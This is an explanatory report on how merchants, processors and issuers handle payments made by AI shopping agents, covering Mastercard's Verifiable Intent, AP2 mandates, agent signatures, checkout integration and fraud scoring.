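| Amount range | At most $299.99 | Credential provider and network |
| Allowed payees | Tennis Warehouse | Credential provider and network |
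| Allowed merchants | Tennis Warehouse | Merchant |
| Line items | One of three listed rackets, two cans of balls | Merchant |
| Reference | The hash of the signed basket limits | Merchant's processor |

Two days later the agent puts together a basket with a listed racket at $264 and two cans at $8 each, for a total of $280. Tennis Warehouse signs the basket, the agent signs both parts of the final order, and the checks run as follows:

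1. The credential provider receives the payment part and may share it with the network. It verifies the signatures and expiry dates, confirms that Tennis Warehouse is an allowed payee, and compares the amounts in cents. Since 28,000 is less than 29,999, it releases a token for the purchase.
2. Tennis Warehouse receives the token and the basket part. It confirms that this is the basket it signed, that it is an allowed merchant, and that the basket contains one listed racket and two cans of balls.
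3. The shop's processor confirms that the payment belongs to that basket and that the basket belongs to the mandate. The payment then goes to the issuer, which can still decline it.

Suppose the agent picks another listed racket at $294, so the basket comes to $310. The amount range check in step 1 catches this, because 31,000 cents is more than the limit of 29,999. The agent gets an error instead of a token. Tennis Warehouse would not have caught this from its own part of the mandate, which has no price limit.

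Next, suppose a different shop sells the same $280 basket. The check on allowed payees stops the payment, again before the agent gets a token. An honest shop would also find that it isn't on the list of allowed merchants. Naming the shop in both lists is useful because a fraudulent shop would skip its own check, and the payee check doesn't depend on the shop's cooperation.

The line items check is stricter than the price limit. If the basket also included a $6 roll of grip tape, the total of $286 would still be under the limit, but the purchase would fail because the tape matches nothing in the mandate. A second racket would fail for the same reason. A checker can also reject a valid basket if it matches items to the wrong requests. If a mandate asks for one can of brand X or Y and another can of brand X, and the basket has one of each brand, a checker that counts the X can toward the first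 request has only the Y can left for the second and wrongly rejects the basket. AP2 suggests treating this as a maximum flow problem, which standard methods can solve to find a valid assignment whenever there is one.

The rules still leave room for error. AP2's upper limit is inclusive, so an agent that translates "under $300" as a maximum of $300 would allow a purchase at exactly $300. That hardly matters, but confusion about units would be serious. AP2 defines the maximum as a whole number of cents but gives an example of 100.50, which only makes sense in dollars. Two developers who read this differently would set limits that differ by a factor of 100.

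### Why the wrong color or size can pass

Suppose the buyer wanted a blue racket with a small grip, and the agent orders a red one with a large grip. It costs $264, comes from Tennis Warehouse, and brings the basket to $280, as before. In Verifiable Intent, software enforces the amount, payee and merchant, while the product's name, brand, color and size are informational. The buyer's signature covers the word "blue", so nobody can later change it to "red" without detection, but no check compares that word with the racket in the basket.

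Product identifiers can close part of this gap. AP2 matches items by identifier and ignores the title, and one of its sample identifiers ends in "womens_9_0", apparently a shoe size. A mandate that lists only the identifier of the blue, small-grip racket would block the red one. This works if the shop gives each color and size its own identifier and the agent looks up the right one before the buyer signs. Identifiers work less well for open-ended requests. An agent told to find a good racket from any shop would have to list every acceptable product at every shop in advance, or leave the products unspecified and rely on the price limit.

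Careful matching doesn't help if the mandate was wrong from the start. A parent who asks for "a racket for my daughter" may approve a list of adult rackets without noticing. Every signature is then genuine and every check passes. The mandate stops an agent from departing from the text the user signed, but if the agent misunderstood the request when it wrote that text, the only protection is the user's own attention. Signed intent is therefore only a partial answer to AI models' errors and "hallucinations", which AP2 presents it as addressing. Pico (2026), in *Mastercard Just Open-Sourced the L3 Authorization Layer*, a post promoting a product for this gap, points out that Mastercard's specification distinguishes proving that an agent had authorization from proving that it deserves trust.

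### What the specification leaves out

Mastercard excludes dispute resolution from Verifiable Intent. A merchant could produce a signed mandate when a buyer complains, but the specification doesn't determine who then bears the loss. Fourez's promise that a clear audit trail will resolve disputes "quickly and fairly" therefore depends on network rules that the specification doesn't contain.

Key management is also outside the specification's scope, though one of the accompanying documents discusses it. A company that adopts the specification has to put a signing key on the buyer's phone, move the buyer to a new key when the phone is lost, and protect the agent's key from theft, or buy these services from a vendor. Mastercard also does not claim that a valid mandate satisfies any law. Its references to PSD2, the European payment directive behind the two-factor rules, are for information only.

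Running totals are another difficulty, and the grocery budget shows why. AP2 lets a user set a budget *B* and allows a new purchase *a* only if

$$a + \sum_i a_i \le B$$

where the *aᵢ* are the purchases already made under the mandate. The first three purchases of $70 add up to $210, so a fourth of $95 should fail. But whoever does the checking has to know about the first three, and no signature on the fourth order contains that information. The same weakness affects the racket mandate, since an agent could present it twice and buy two $280 baskets, each within the limits. AP2 forbids agents to reuse a mandate in this way, but that rule binds the very party whose mistakes the mandate is supposed to contain. A credential provider or network that keeps its own count is a firmer safeguard.

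In its draft framework for agents' card payments, EMVCo proposes a shared record for such cases. Its "Intent Services" would let the parties to a payment register, look up and manage the consumer's authorization before, during and after the transaction. EMVCo says these services would complement Verifiable Intent, an existing solution.

Borthwick and Msebenzi (2026), in *Verifiable Intent — environment.\* Constraint Family*, object that mandates describe the transaction but not the state of the world when it happens. An agent could hold a valid mandate to buy shares on an exchange that has halted trading, or to pay in stablecoins from a wallet that no longer holds enough money. They propose a new family of limits, in which the mandate would name an outside source, such as a service that reports whether an exchange is open. The checker would need a recent signed statement from that source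 before testing anything else, and the purchase would stop if the statement were missing or unfavorable.

The objection is correct, but it matters more for trading and stablecoins than for a racket bought by card, because Tennis Warehouse knows whether it has the racket in stock and the issuer checks the buyer's credit at authorization. The proposal also wouldn't help a buyer who receives a racket as a birthday present while the mandate is still active. No outside source would report the gift, so she would have to cancel the mandate herself. The proposal is an independent submission to the IETF, not a standard. Both authors work for companies in this area, and Borthwick has disclosed a patent that covers the wallet check.

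Adding new types of limit also has a drawback. Under both Verifiable Intent and AP2, a checker that doesn't recognize a type of limit must treat the check as failed. This is the safe choice, because ignoring the limit could give the agent more freedom than the consumer intended. But if a consumer sets a new type of limit, the agent can't buy autonomously from any shop whose software doesn't yet recognize it, although under AP2 the shop can ask the consumer to approve the purchase directly.

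### How Verifiable Intent relates to AP2, and whether anyone uses it

Google announced AP2 in September 2025. Its first version had separate mandates for the user's intent, the cart and the payment, and older articles still describe that design. Version 0.2 has a checkout mandate and a payment mandate. Each can be "open", meaning it contains limits, or "closed", meaning it is tied to one finished order. FARIGATE, which makes software for checking agents' payments, documents the change between versions. Google has since donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, where two working groups are continuing to standardize it.

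Verifiable Intent uses the same basic design and credential format as AP2. Mastercard describes it as aligned with AP2 but usable with other protocols. AP2 is broader because it also specifies the order of messages and which party has to check what. Verifiable Intent concentrates on the credentials, so a company could use Verifiable Intent mandates in a purchase that otherwise follows AP2.

Verifiable Intent and AP2's *Agent Authorization* differ in whom a merchant has to trust. Verifiable Intent starts with a credential provider that vouches for the user's key. *Agent Authorization* allows that too, but it also allows a simpler arrangement in which the agent's operator obtains the user's consent and signs the mandate with its own key. The simpler arrangement is easier to launch because users need no credential in advance. But if the agent buys the wrong thing, the evidence that the user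 agreed to the purchase comes from the agent's operator.

Verifiable Intent and AP2 also treat the consumer's card differently. Layer 1 of Verifiable Intent contains the last four digits of a particular card, which fits Mastercard's position that agents should use the card the consumer chose. AP2 lets the user approve a list of payment methods, and its sample list includes both a card and an account on UPI, India's instant bank transfer system. An agent with that mandate could pick whichever was cheaper.

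Sources differ on how many types of limit Verifiable Intent has. Mastercard's summary of the specification, which was still draft 0.1 on April 20, 2026, mentions five. In August, Borthwick and Msebenzi listed seven: the five in the racket example plus budgets and recurring purchases. An implementation for ZeroClaw, an AI agent program, has eight. AP2 defines ten, adding limits on the payment method, the payment date and the firms that may initiate a bank transfer. Mastercard may have added types without updating its summary. Since an unrecognized limit blocks a purchase, developers should confirm that their partners support the same types.

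Ordinary purchases probably do not use any of this yet. In March, Fourez wrote that Mastercard would build Verifiable Intent into Agent Pay "in the coming months" and release the developer tools soon. Mastercard has not publicly confirmed that the integration is live. Its merchant guidance from around March described consumers returning to complete delayed purchases themselves, which suggests that autonomous mode was not in general use.

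Later comments from the industry support the same conclusion. Worldpay, a large payment processor, endorsed Verifiable Intent at its launch, but by August it was describing Verifiable Intent and AP2 as specifications that "sketch" a verifiable mandate. In September, Andrew Shikiar, the head of the FIDO Alliance, argued in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that the industry still had to establish open standards for delegated purchases. Developers can download and try working code for both specifications, and some companies may be running pilots, but a merchant preparing for agents in late 2026 should still expect many of them to arrive with a token and no mandate.

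## Recognizing the agent and taking its token at checkout

Before a merchant can take an agent's token, it has to let the agent onto its site. Online shops use software to block bots, which are automated visitors that copy prices, test stolen card numbers or buy up scarce stock for resale. Bots account for 54% of web traffic, according to *No Shirt, No Shoes, No Service for Bots* (Tunguz, 2026). An agent buying running shoes for a customer looks much like these bots. It often connects from a data center whose addresses keep changing, and it may fail a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from machines. If the shop blocks the agent, it loses a sale and may not find out that it did.

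Some shops block agents on purpose. Parvez (2026), in *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*, separates these blocks from general security measures and from cases where a site misclassifies an agent as a scraper, a program that copies a site's pages. Amazon blocks agents while some other retailers accept them, according to Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026). Slashdot's *Will AI Bots Ever Catch on for Online Shopping?* (2026) reports that Walmart welcomes them.

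Tunguz, a venture capitalist, thinks the reason for keeping agents out is commercial. Shoppers see advertisements, seat upgrades, trip insurance and extended warranties before they pay, and an agent ignores them. He estimates that these extras make up 12% to 20% of revenue and 100% to 127% of operating profit at Amazon and United Airlines. A shoe shop that sells few extras has much less reason to keep agents out.

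US law seems to let merchants decide whether to admit agents. According to Mastercard's summary of *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a federal court ruled in March 2026 that a customer's consent doesn't give an agent the right to use a shop's site. But a shop can also block agents without having decided to. Digital Matters' *AI Shopping Agents Are Getting Blocked* (2026) warns that new default settings at Cloudflare block them. Cloudflare runs a content delivery network (CDN), a set of servers between a website and its visitors that speeds up delivery and filters traffic. It is also Mastercard's partner in recognizing agents, but that partnership doesn't necessarily open a merchant's site to them.

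### How an agent shows who runs it

Many sites recognize bots by their internet address or by the name that visiting software gives for itself. Addresses change often, and anyone can fake the name. Web Bot Auth is an emerging standard by which an agent signs its web requests so that a site can verify who runs it. It builds on RFC 9421, an existing internet standard for signing web messages. Mastercard's *Level 1* guide describes the process, which works like this when an agent opens a page at the shoe shop:

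1. The agent's operator has already created a pair of keys and put the public one in a directory. Mastercard runs a directory for Agent Pay, and OpenAI publishes ChatGPT's key on its own site.
2. The agent assembles a short text from parts of its request, such as the shop's domain and the page's path. It adds the time, an expiry time, the name of its key, a tag for the type of agent, and a nonce, a random value that it uses only once.
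3. The agent signs the text with its private key and sends the signature along with the request and the directory's address.
4. The shop or its CDN rebuilds the text from the request it received, fetches the public key and checks the signature.
5. It also checks that the signature is current, that its total lifetime is no more than eight minutes, and that the nonce is new.
6. If all of this is in order, it admits the agent. Mastercard advises blocking a request whose signature fails. A visitor without a signature goes through the shop's usual bot checks.

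In symbols, with the key's name and a few other details left out:

$$s=\mathrm{Sign}_{\text{private}}(\text{domain},\ \text{path},\ \text{created},\ \text{expires},\ \text{nonce},\ \text{tag})$$

As with a passkey, including the domain stops a dishonest shop from reusing the signature elsewhere. The nonce stops a thief from copying a request and sending it to the same shop again.

Mastercard recommends that merchants let their CDN check the agent. Cloudflare, Akamai and Fastly support this, and the merchant turns it on on a settings page. The merchant also adds the card networks' directories to its trusted sources and writes a rule that admits signed agents, if the CDN doesn't do this automatically.

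Writing the check in the shop's own software is riskier, as Mastercard's sample code shows. The code accepts Visa's two tags but omits Mastercard's own, so a shop that copied it would refuse every Agent Pay agent. The guide's example Agent Pay request has a signature that lasts an hour, so it would fail the eight-minute rule. The sample code also fetches the key from whatever directory is named in the request, with no visible check that the shop trusts that directory. Unless the software library makes that check, a fraudster could publish a key on their own website and pass as a trusted agent.

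The standard is also unfinished. Mastercard describes the main specification as on the IETF standards track, but *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), the June 2026 draft by engineers at Cloudflare and Google, is intended only to be informational. *Verify an AI Agent*, an independent guide last reviewed in August 2026, lists three drafts and says none had become a single working group document. Cloudflare, Anthropic and OpenAI use the method in production anyway. A CDN can keep up with changes to the drafts more easily than a shop can.

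### What a valid signature does and doesn't establish

A valid signature shows that someone with the registered key sent the request recently and that nobody has changed the signed parts. If the key comes from Mastercard's directory, the shop also knows that the agent has passed Mastercard's certification. If it comes from ChatGPT's directory, the shop knows only that OpenAI runs the agent.

The signature identifies the agent but not the customer using it. A regular customer and a thief with a stolen card could both use ChatGPT's agent and arrive with valid signatures made with OpenAI's key. The signature also doesn't show whether the customer wants the product, which a mandate is meant to show, or whether a web page has tricked the agent. Mastercard tells merchants to keep running their normal fraud checks.

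In Mastercard's example, the signature covers the shop's domain and the page's path but not the contents of the form. A malicious script on the checkout page could change the card number after the agent has entered it, and the signature would still be valid. Detecting this change requires a separate check on the payment data.

A signature also doesn't determine what the merchant should allow an agent to do, and *Verify an AI Agent* argues that the merchant has to set this policy first. Mastercard suggests letting all agents browse, since an agent that can't see a product won't recommend it. Certified agents get a simple checkout. The shop can ask uncertified agents to sign in to a customer account or confirm an email address, and can cap what they spend. This seems sensible for most shops, though one that sells concert tickets or limited-edition shoes may want stricter rules, because resellers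 can use the same open-source agents as ordinary customers.

### Letting the agent fill in the checkout form

A merchant can sell to agents through its ordinary website or through a direct connection between its systems and the agent's. The website is quicker to prepare. Mastercard's rules for website sales to agents are in the Agent Pay Acceptance Framework, which Fourez introduced in October 2025. The framework covers recognizing agents, taking their tokens and exchanging data with them.

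Under the framework, the agent pays through the shop's existing form with a Dynamic Token Verification Code (DTVC). Fourez uses this term for an agentic token formatted to fit the standard card fields, but in Mastercard's developer documentation the DTVC is only the one-time code that goes in the security-code field. The same page calls it a "Validation" code. Merchants may see the term used either way.

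The agent enters a token number, an expiry date and a three-digit code. In Mastercard's test data, the token number has 16 digits, the expiry date is December 2031 and the code is 123. The number and date stay the same from one purchase to the next, but the code changes. The code does the job of a cryptogram in a checkout form that has no field for one. Only 1,000 codes are possible, so the protection presumably depends on each code expiring quickly and on Mastercard limiting wrong guesses.

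Mastercard's *Making Payments* describes the steps. The agent's operator requests a code for the chosen card, and Mastercard returns it with the token number and expiry date. Once these are entered in the checkout form and the customer has confirmed the purchase, the shop's processor sends them to Mastercard as it would for any card. Mastercard checks the code and tells the issuer whether it has done so, and the issuer approves or declines the payment.

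The shop's payment form needs no changes in principle, but the agent has to be able to read it. Some agents work from screenshots, some from the page's code, and some from the accessibility tree, a simplified description of the page that browsers prepare for blind users' screen readers. Mastercard therefore advises merchants to label every field, use the standard field names that let browsers fill in addresses and card details, and avoid custom-built fields and menus. Shops that already work well with screen readers have done most of this.

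The merchant learns little more from this kind of order than from any guest order. It knows what the customer is buying, because the agent filled the merchant's own cart, and it gets the customer's name, address and email address from the form. It doesn't get the customer's spending limits or loyalty number. Mastercard intends the DTVC for guest checkouts, so the order normally isn't linked to a loyalty account unless the merchant does more work. The merchant remains the seller of record, which means it legally makes the sale and handles returns and complaints.

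The main advantage is that any agent that can use a browser can buy this way, and the merchant needs no agreement with an AI company. The main drawback is reliability. Mastercard warns of "lower success rates" when agents have to work out complicated pages.

### Learning who the customer is and checking the card fields

A merchant can also keep the form and write software to read the extra data that certified agents send. Mastercard's *Level 2* guide describes two such additions, the first of which is the customer's identity token. The merchant checks the token's signature and expiry date, finds the customer in its own records and applies member prices or credits points. If the customer already has an account under another identifier, the merchant has to link the two identifiers.

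The second is a hash of what the agent meant to enter in the card fields:

$$h = H(\text{card number},\ \text{month},\ \text{year},\ \text{security code})$$

The agent signs *h* and sends it separately from the form. The shop hashes what arrived in the form and compares the result with *h*. If they differ, either a script has altered the form or the agent has mistyped something, and Mastercard tells the shop to decline the payment. This check closes the gap left by the request's signature. But Mastercard labels its sample code conceptual and warns that the exact format may vary, so a developer has to work from the full specification. A small formatting error would make the shop decline every genuine payment it checked.

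Fourez also said merchants could receive the customer's basket, transaction limits and time window. But Verifiable Intent, a later design, hides the spending limit from merchants, so they probably shouldn't plan on seeing it.

Mastercard also recommends a separate checkout page for agents, without pop-ups, newsletter forms, compulsory registration or offers of extra products. This should help agents finish checkout, but it removes extras that Tunguz identifies as a large source of income. A merchant should work out what those offers earn before removing them.

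Another option is WebMCP, a browser feature developed by Google and Microsoft that lets a shop present its search box or checkout form as a tool an agent can call directly. It reached Chrome as an early preview in February 2026. The *Level 2* guide reports up to 98% task accuracy in early implementations, but most merchants can wait until several browsers support it in their regular releases.

### Connecting directly to the agent

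With a direct connection, the agent doesn't use the shop's web pages. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe developed the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) for this, and Google developed the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP). Both define how an agent's software gets product and price information from a shop's software and places an order. Neither protocol is itself a payment method, as Checkout.com's *Agentic commerce* points out about UCP. The agent can still pay with a Mastercard token, as Fourez and Haymond said of Instant Checkout, which ran on ACP.

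Under ACP, the merchant sets up web addresses that the agent's software can call. The agent opens a checkout session, and each time the agent changes something, the merchant sends back the current cart with authoritative totals. The merchant remains the system of record for orders, payments, taxes and compliance, according to the January 2026 version of the specification, *Agentic Checkout Protocol*.

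UCP works similarly. In the version that the payment processor Adyen documents, the shop recalculates the total after a delivery method is chosen. The shopper's payment details then become a single-use token, and submitting that token completes the order. If the agent cancels, the shop releases the stock it reserved.

Supporting either protocol takes considerably more work than a form. The merchant has to build and maintain the connection, publish a file that describes what it supports, and keep a feed of products, prices and stock up to date. For ACP, merchants first have to join the AI company's program, and they can then update the feed as often as every 15 minutes. For UCP, they have to set up their products in Google's Merchant Center. A shop on a large platform may get much of this from the platform. Shopify, for example, has adopted UCP. Mastercard also offers Agent Connect, a single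 connection to several agents, starting in the United States.

In return, the merchant gets the basket and delivery choice as structured data. UCP lets a shop declare that it supports loyalty programs. The guide *Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP)* also describes optional extensions for discount codes, privacy consent and AP2 mandates, which carry signed evidence of what the customer allowed. As with a form, the merchant is still the seller of record, and Checkout.com stresses that the merchant remains responsible for fraud and disputes.

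Mastercard expects the highest success rates from direct connections, because the agent doesn't have to read a web page and so can't misread it. But a merchant that connects directly risks depending on an AI company's plans. According to the digital agency Digital Applied (2026), OpenAI closed Instant Checkout in March 2026, about six months after launching it, though ACP itself continues. A merchant that had built its connection mainly for Instant Checkout lost much of the benefit.

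Mastercard's *Level 3 Agentic Commerce* recommends preparing the website before building a direct connection. That is good advice for a small shop, because work on its pages helps with every agent and with human customers. A large retailer that already gets many visits from ChatGPT or Gemini has a better case for doing both at once.

### Whether to support Visa's protocol too

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol does the same job as the recognition part of Mastercard's framework and also builds on RFC 9421. The agent sends its intent, customer information and, optionally, payment data, according to Help Net Security's *Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol sets new standard for secure agentic transactions*. VentureBeat reports that the merchant or its CDN checks the agent's signature against Visa's registry of approved agents.

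| | Mastercard | Visa |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | One tag for both browsing and checkout | Separate tags for browsing and checkout |
| Basic work for the merchant | A CDN setting and a readable form | The same |
| Customer identity | A token issued by Mastercard | A token issued by Visa, with optional device and location data |
| Loyalty number | No separate field, so the shop looks the customer up | Can accompany the identity token |
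| Card fields | A signed hash | A signed hash |
| Seller of record | The merchant | The merchant |

Visa's separate tags have a small security benefit. Visa ties each signature to the merchant's domain and to either browsing or payment, so a signature made for browsing can't be used to pay. Mastercard's single tag doesn't make this distinction, although its signature covers the page's path. Visa's loyalty field could save a merchant more work, because the merchant can credit a membership number without first matching an unfamiliar identifier to an account.

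A merchant doesn't have to support either network's system for recognizing agents. Tokens from both networks fit in an ordinary checkout form, so a merchant that doesn't check signatures can still take them as long as it doesn't block agents. But a merchant that checks signatures and admits only agents with Mastercard's tag could turn away customers who pay with Visa cards.

Visa's *From bot to buyer* acknowledges that merchants can't practically build a custom integration for each AI platform. Accepting both networks' signatures at the CDN takes little more than an extra rule, but reading the identity and payment data takes separate code for each network because the fields differ. A merchant could reasonably accept both signatures from the start and write the identity code first for whichever network brings more orders from agents.

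### How purchases fail and what the merchant sees

| Failure | What the merchant sees | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| The site blocks the agent as a bot | Signed requests that end at a CAPTCHA or an error page | The CDN's default bot rules and its list of accepted tags |
| The form rejects the code | Repeated errors on the payment page | Custom-built card fields and missing labels |
| Mastercard refuses to issue a code | A full cart with no attempt to pay | Whether the merchant has told Mastercard it accepts only real card numbers |
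| The price changes before payment | The agent leaves once it sees the final total | Outdated prices, and shipping or tax that appears only at the end |
| The shop doesn't recognize a loyalty member | Duplicate guest accounts and complaints about missing points | Whether the shop reads the identity token |

The refused code is the hardest to diagnose because the refusal happens before the agent fills in the form, so the shop has no record of a failed payment. Mastercard's sample error adds to the difficulty because its first line is about a locked user account, and the real reason, that the merchant prefers card numbers, appears further down. An agent that passed on only the first line would send the customer to their bank about a problem the shop had caused.

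Price changes are more common in ordinary online shopping than this table might suggest. People usually accept them, but agents are less flexible. If the shoes cost $95 and the customer has set a limit of $100, a $12 shipping charge takes the total over the limit and stops the purchase. An agent filling in a checkout form may not learn of that charge until the last page. Under ACP and UCP the price can still change, but the shop sends a new total as soon as the agent chooses a delivery method, so the agent can pick a cheaper one or ask the customer.

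A shop can also lose an order by requesting 3-D Secure, an extra check in which the issuer asks the cardholder to confirm an online payment, because an agent usually can't complete it. Mastercard advises merchants to skip the check for agents they have recognized, or to accept that it will come back without a confirmation.

Mastercard's *Preparing for Agentic Commerce* recommends testing with several kinds of agents and provoking errors, for example with an invalid card or an out-of-stock item. Even a small shop can ask two or three popular agents to buy something cheap and watch where they get stuck. This costs almost nothing and finds problems that checking the settings would miss.

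### Is it really "no-code"?

Fourez called form filling a "no-code approach" that opens agentic commerce to businesses of all sizes. This description is accurate in two respects. A merchant can turn on the signature check in its CDN's settings, and the token fits the fields a checkout form already has.

The claim is weaker for the purchase as a whole. In its later guide, Mastercard promises "minimal changes" instead of none. These include relabeling form fields and adjusting when the shop asks for 3-D Secure. A standard shopping platform may handle them, but on a custom-built site somebody has to write code.

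The most useful outside evidence is Hunt's (2026) test of 122 Shopify stores, *Your Store Is 'Agent-Ready' By Default*. Agents could build a checkout but couldn't answer basic questions about delivery or cancellation. Hunt tested what Shopify gives its merchants, not Agent Pay, so the result doesn't measure how often a DTVC goes through. But it shows that a store can be technically open to agents and still be hard for them to buy from. If a customer needs shoes by Friday and the agent can't find out when they will arrive, it may well choose another shop.

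Fixing that takes little programming, since the merchant mainly has to publish its delivery times and cancellation terms clearly. Recognizing loyalty members and checking the card hash require a developer, even if the basic form already works on the site.

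## Processing and approving the payment

After the agent submits the shoe shop's checkout form, the shop's processor receives what look like ordinary card details. This saves the processor work, but it also means that a processor can handle the payment without noticing that it came from an agent, or cause it to fail by running a routine that is harmless for ordinary cards.

### From the checkout form to the issuer

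The processor turns the order into an authorization request, a message with a fixed field for each piece of data. The token goes in the card number field and the Dynamic Token Verification Code goes in the security code field. The processor has to send the code even if it usually treats that field as optional. Cybersource, a payment gateway owned by Visa, requires the field for a similar product, in which a web browser fills in a token and a three-digit code. But Cybersource supports the field on only three of its connections to processors, so a shop that uses another connection may be unable to send the code. If the shop connects directly to the agent, the processor may receive a full cryptogram, which has its own field.

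Mastercard then checks the code, the token's status and any limits on the token. A legitimate purchase can fail these checks. In Mastercard's sample request for a code, the requester supplies the merchant's name and web address, an amount and a currency. If the shoe shop sells through a larger platform and the processor submits the platform's name, the payment might not match a token limited to the shop. Such intermediaries are common enough that Mastercard revised its rules for identifying them in October 2026, according to Marqeta's *26.Q4 Articles Under Development* (2026), a list of network changes from a company that runs card programs for issuers. It is also unclear whether the charge must match the amount in the request for the code. A processor can find out by testing an order whose shipping cost changes at the last moment.

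Many shops that check a card before charging it send a request for $0 to confirm that the account is open, then a second request for the real amount. The $0 request may use up the one-time code and leave none for the charge, so sending one request for the full amount is safer.

If the checks succeed, Mastercard looks up the real card and the issuer decides whether to approve the payment, as usual. The reason for a decline matters more than it does with a human shopper, because an agent may resubmit the same form several times in a few seconds, which looks like a thief testing stolen cards. Marqeta lists Visa's new response code for fraud declines as mandatory for acquirers and issuers from the October 2026 release. If a processor reports every decline as "payment failed", the agent lacks the information it needs to stop retrying.

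If the connection drops after the issuer approves the payment, the agent may not receive the answer and may submit the order again, paying twice. Many processors let a shop attach an idempotency key to a payment request, a label that stays the same when the shop repeats the request. The processor then recognizes the repeat and returns the original answer without charging again. The shop has to reuse the key when the agent resubmits the form, but it may not do so if it treats every submission as a new order.

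### Which fields identify an agent

A shop that ignores agents' signatures can still take the token, and an issuer can approve the payment without knowing that software placed the order. PYMNTS's *Visa and Mastercard Put Tokens in Charge of AI Commerce* (2026) therefore goes too far in describing recognition of the agent by the merchant, the issuer and the network as a requirement for any purchase.

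Under Mastercard's playbook, the shop receives the agent's web signature and the hash of the card details in the headers of a web request, then processes the payment through its existing systems. The issuer doesn't receive those headers, so it can only learn that an agent was involved from the payment message or the network's own records.

Public summaries list several kinds of data that could help:

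| Data | What the issuer can learn from it | Effective date |
|---|---|---|
| Mastercard's digital commerce solutions indicator | Which program a digital purchase belongs to | New values from October 23, 2026 |
| Mastercard's Digital Payment Data | Which third parties took part in a tokenized payment | Issuers must receive it from November 10, 2026 |
| Mastercard's digital validation results | The results of checks on a remote purchase | November 10, 2026 |
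| Mastercard's token assurance method | How much checking stands behind the token | New values from October 23, 2026 |
| Visa's digital commerce authentication indicator | How the customer confirmed the purchase, including by passkey | Compulsory in stages during 2026 |

Marqeta describes each Mastercard change in about a sentence, without mentioning agents. The digital commerce solutions indicator is the most likely place for an Agent Pay marker, since Mastercard added values to it to identify programs better. For Visa's indicator, Marqeta's *Card Network Certifications* lists two values for payments confirmed with a passkey. These values show how the consumer confirmed something, but not whether an agent was involved, since a person shopping without one can use a passkey too. Visa can also send the issuer the consumer's contact details and billing address. The requirement began in Europe,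 the United States and parts of Asia, and reached the other regions in October, according to DECTA's *CS MNR 26 Release Notes*.

An issuer may also be able to recognize an agent from the identifier that the network assigns to each token requestor. But if one intermediary, such as Basis Theory, requests tokens for dozens of agents, the identifier may identify only the intermediary. Visa (2026) came closest to promising a field that identifies the agent when it announced in June that its tokens would carry more detail on the type of transaction, where the token is being used and "who is making the payment".

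Issuers should ask Mastercard which value marks an Agent Pay purchase, and whether it also appears in clearing and dispute records. If it appears only at authorization, an employee handling a complaint six weeks later can't use it.

New values can cause declines if an issuer's software doesn't recognize them. SoFi Tech Solutions' *Card Network Mandates* covers new Mastercard authentication codes from October 23, including one for passkeys. The company updated its processing for issuers so that it wouldn't wrongly decline payments that carry these codes.

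Vorniceanu (2026), in *[MPE 2026] Strategic talks*, reports Mastercard's figure that 99% of issuers are enabled for agentic tokens. The figure is weak evidence of how well those issuers can tell an agent's purchase from a person's.

### Why a fraud model can misread an agent

A fraud model estimates how likely a payment is to be fraudulent, mostly by comparing it with past payments. An agent differs from the usual customer in several ways at once. It may use an unfamiliar device, complete a form in seconds and connect from a data center. Visa acknowledges that agents often match the patterns that older fraud systems are set to block.

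The error is easiest to see in the odds of fraud:

$$\frac{P(\text{fraud}\mid\text{signals})}{P(\text{genuine}\mid\text{signals})}=\frac{P(\text{fraud})}{P(\text{genuine})}\times\frac{P(\text{signals}\mid\text{fraud})}{P(\text{signals}\mid\text{genuine})}$$

In a made-up example, one purchase in 1,000 is fraudulent. Among human shoppers, an unfamiliar device is 5 times as common in fraudulent purchases as in genuine ones, a data-center address 8 times and a very fast checkout 3 times. If a purchase has all three signals, a simple model that treats them as independent multiplies the ratios to get 120, which raises the estimated chance of fraud from 0.1% to about 11%. But if almost every genuine agent purchase also has all three, the signals are about as common in genuine agent purchases as in fraudulent ones. The combined ratio is then close to 1, and the estimate should stay near the fraud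 rate for agents in general. Nobody has much history yet from which to calculate that rate.

The misreading may well happen before the issuer sees the payment. The shop and its processor can see the device and the internet address. A basic authorization request contains neither, though issuers can get such data through 3-D Secure or separate data-sharing programs. The issuer's model is more likely to react to the purchase itself, such as four orders within a minute, at 3 a.m., from shops the customer has never used.

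Visa's Agent Score rates websites so that merchants can see whether agents can navigate their sites and complete tasks there. Two other tools in Visa's June announcement could help issuers instead. The token assurance signal reflects how a token was set up and how it has been used since. The Large Transaction Model is an AI model trained on billions of transactions to catch more fraud with fewer wrongful declines. Visa gave no results for either tool on agents' purchases.

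Visa is also adding agent-specific signals and behavior patterns to its real-time risk checks, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Maps a Path to Agentic Commerce That Feels Familiar — and Safe*. PYMNTS's *The KYA Moment* reports that Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets merchants signal to issuers that a verified agent started a payment. For that to work, the processor has to carry the signal from the merchant's web systems into the payment message.

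Mastercard's October changes include a Spend Auth Score for issuers in Canada, Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and the United States. The name suggests it is meant for approval decisions, but Marqeta's summary does not connect it to agents.

Scores based on a token's history are less useful when an agent pays with a new or single-use token. If the buyer enrolls a card on Monday and the agent buys shoes on Tuesday, the token has almost no history, however careful the enrollment was, and a single-use token never builds one up. Mastercard's new assurance value for "tenured" tokens presumably won't help in these cases. An issuer would do better to look at the agent's record across all its customers, provided the payment data identifies the agent.

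Issuers shouldn't approve a payment just because a known agent made it, since a thief can use a certified agent too. It is better to use agent data to compare the purchase with other agents' purchases and with what this customer has allowed. Visa's program for banks also lets issuers limit how much an agent can spend and under what conditions, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Debuts Agentic Program to Help Banks Test AI Payments*. Banco Santander used the program to have an agent buy a book with a Visa credential issued in Spain. The purchase was authorized and settled without manual input from the consumer, but a single purchase can't show how well a fraud model works.

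### Orders that don't end with one approval

Suppose the agent orders the $100 shoes and $15 socks, and the socks ship four days later. The simplest solution, which requires only one code, is one authorization for $115 and two clearing records, for $100 and $15.

Some shops instead request a new authorization for each parcel. They can't reuse the one-time code, so the processor has to submit the second request as a merchant-initiated transaction (a charge the merchant makes under an earlier permission while the customer is absent) and link it to the first approval. Even then, a single-use token may still be declined. Since October 23, Mastercard has required issuers in the United States and Canada to be able to receive data that matches clearing records to authorizations. This should make it easier for the issuer to keep $15 on hold for the socks after the shoes have shipped.

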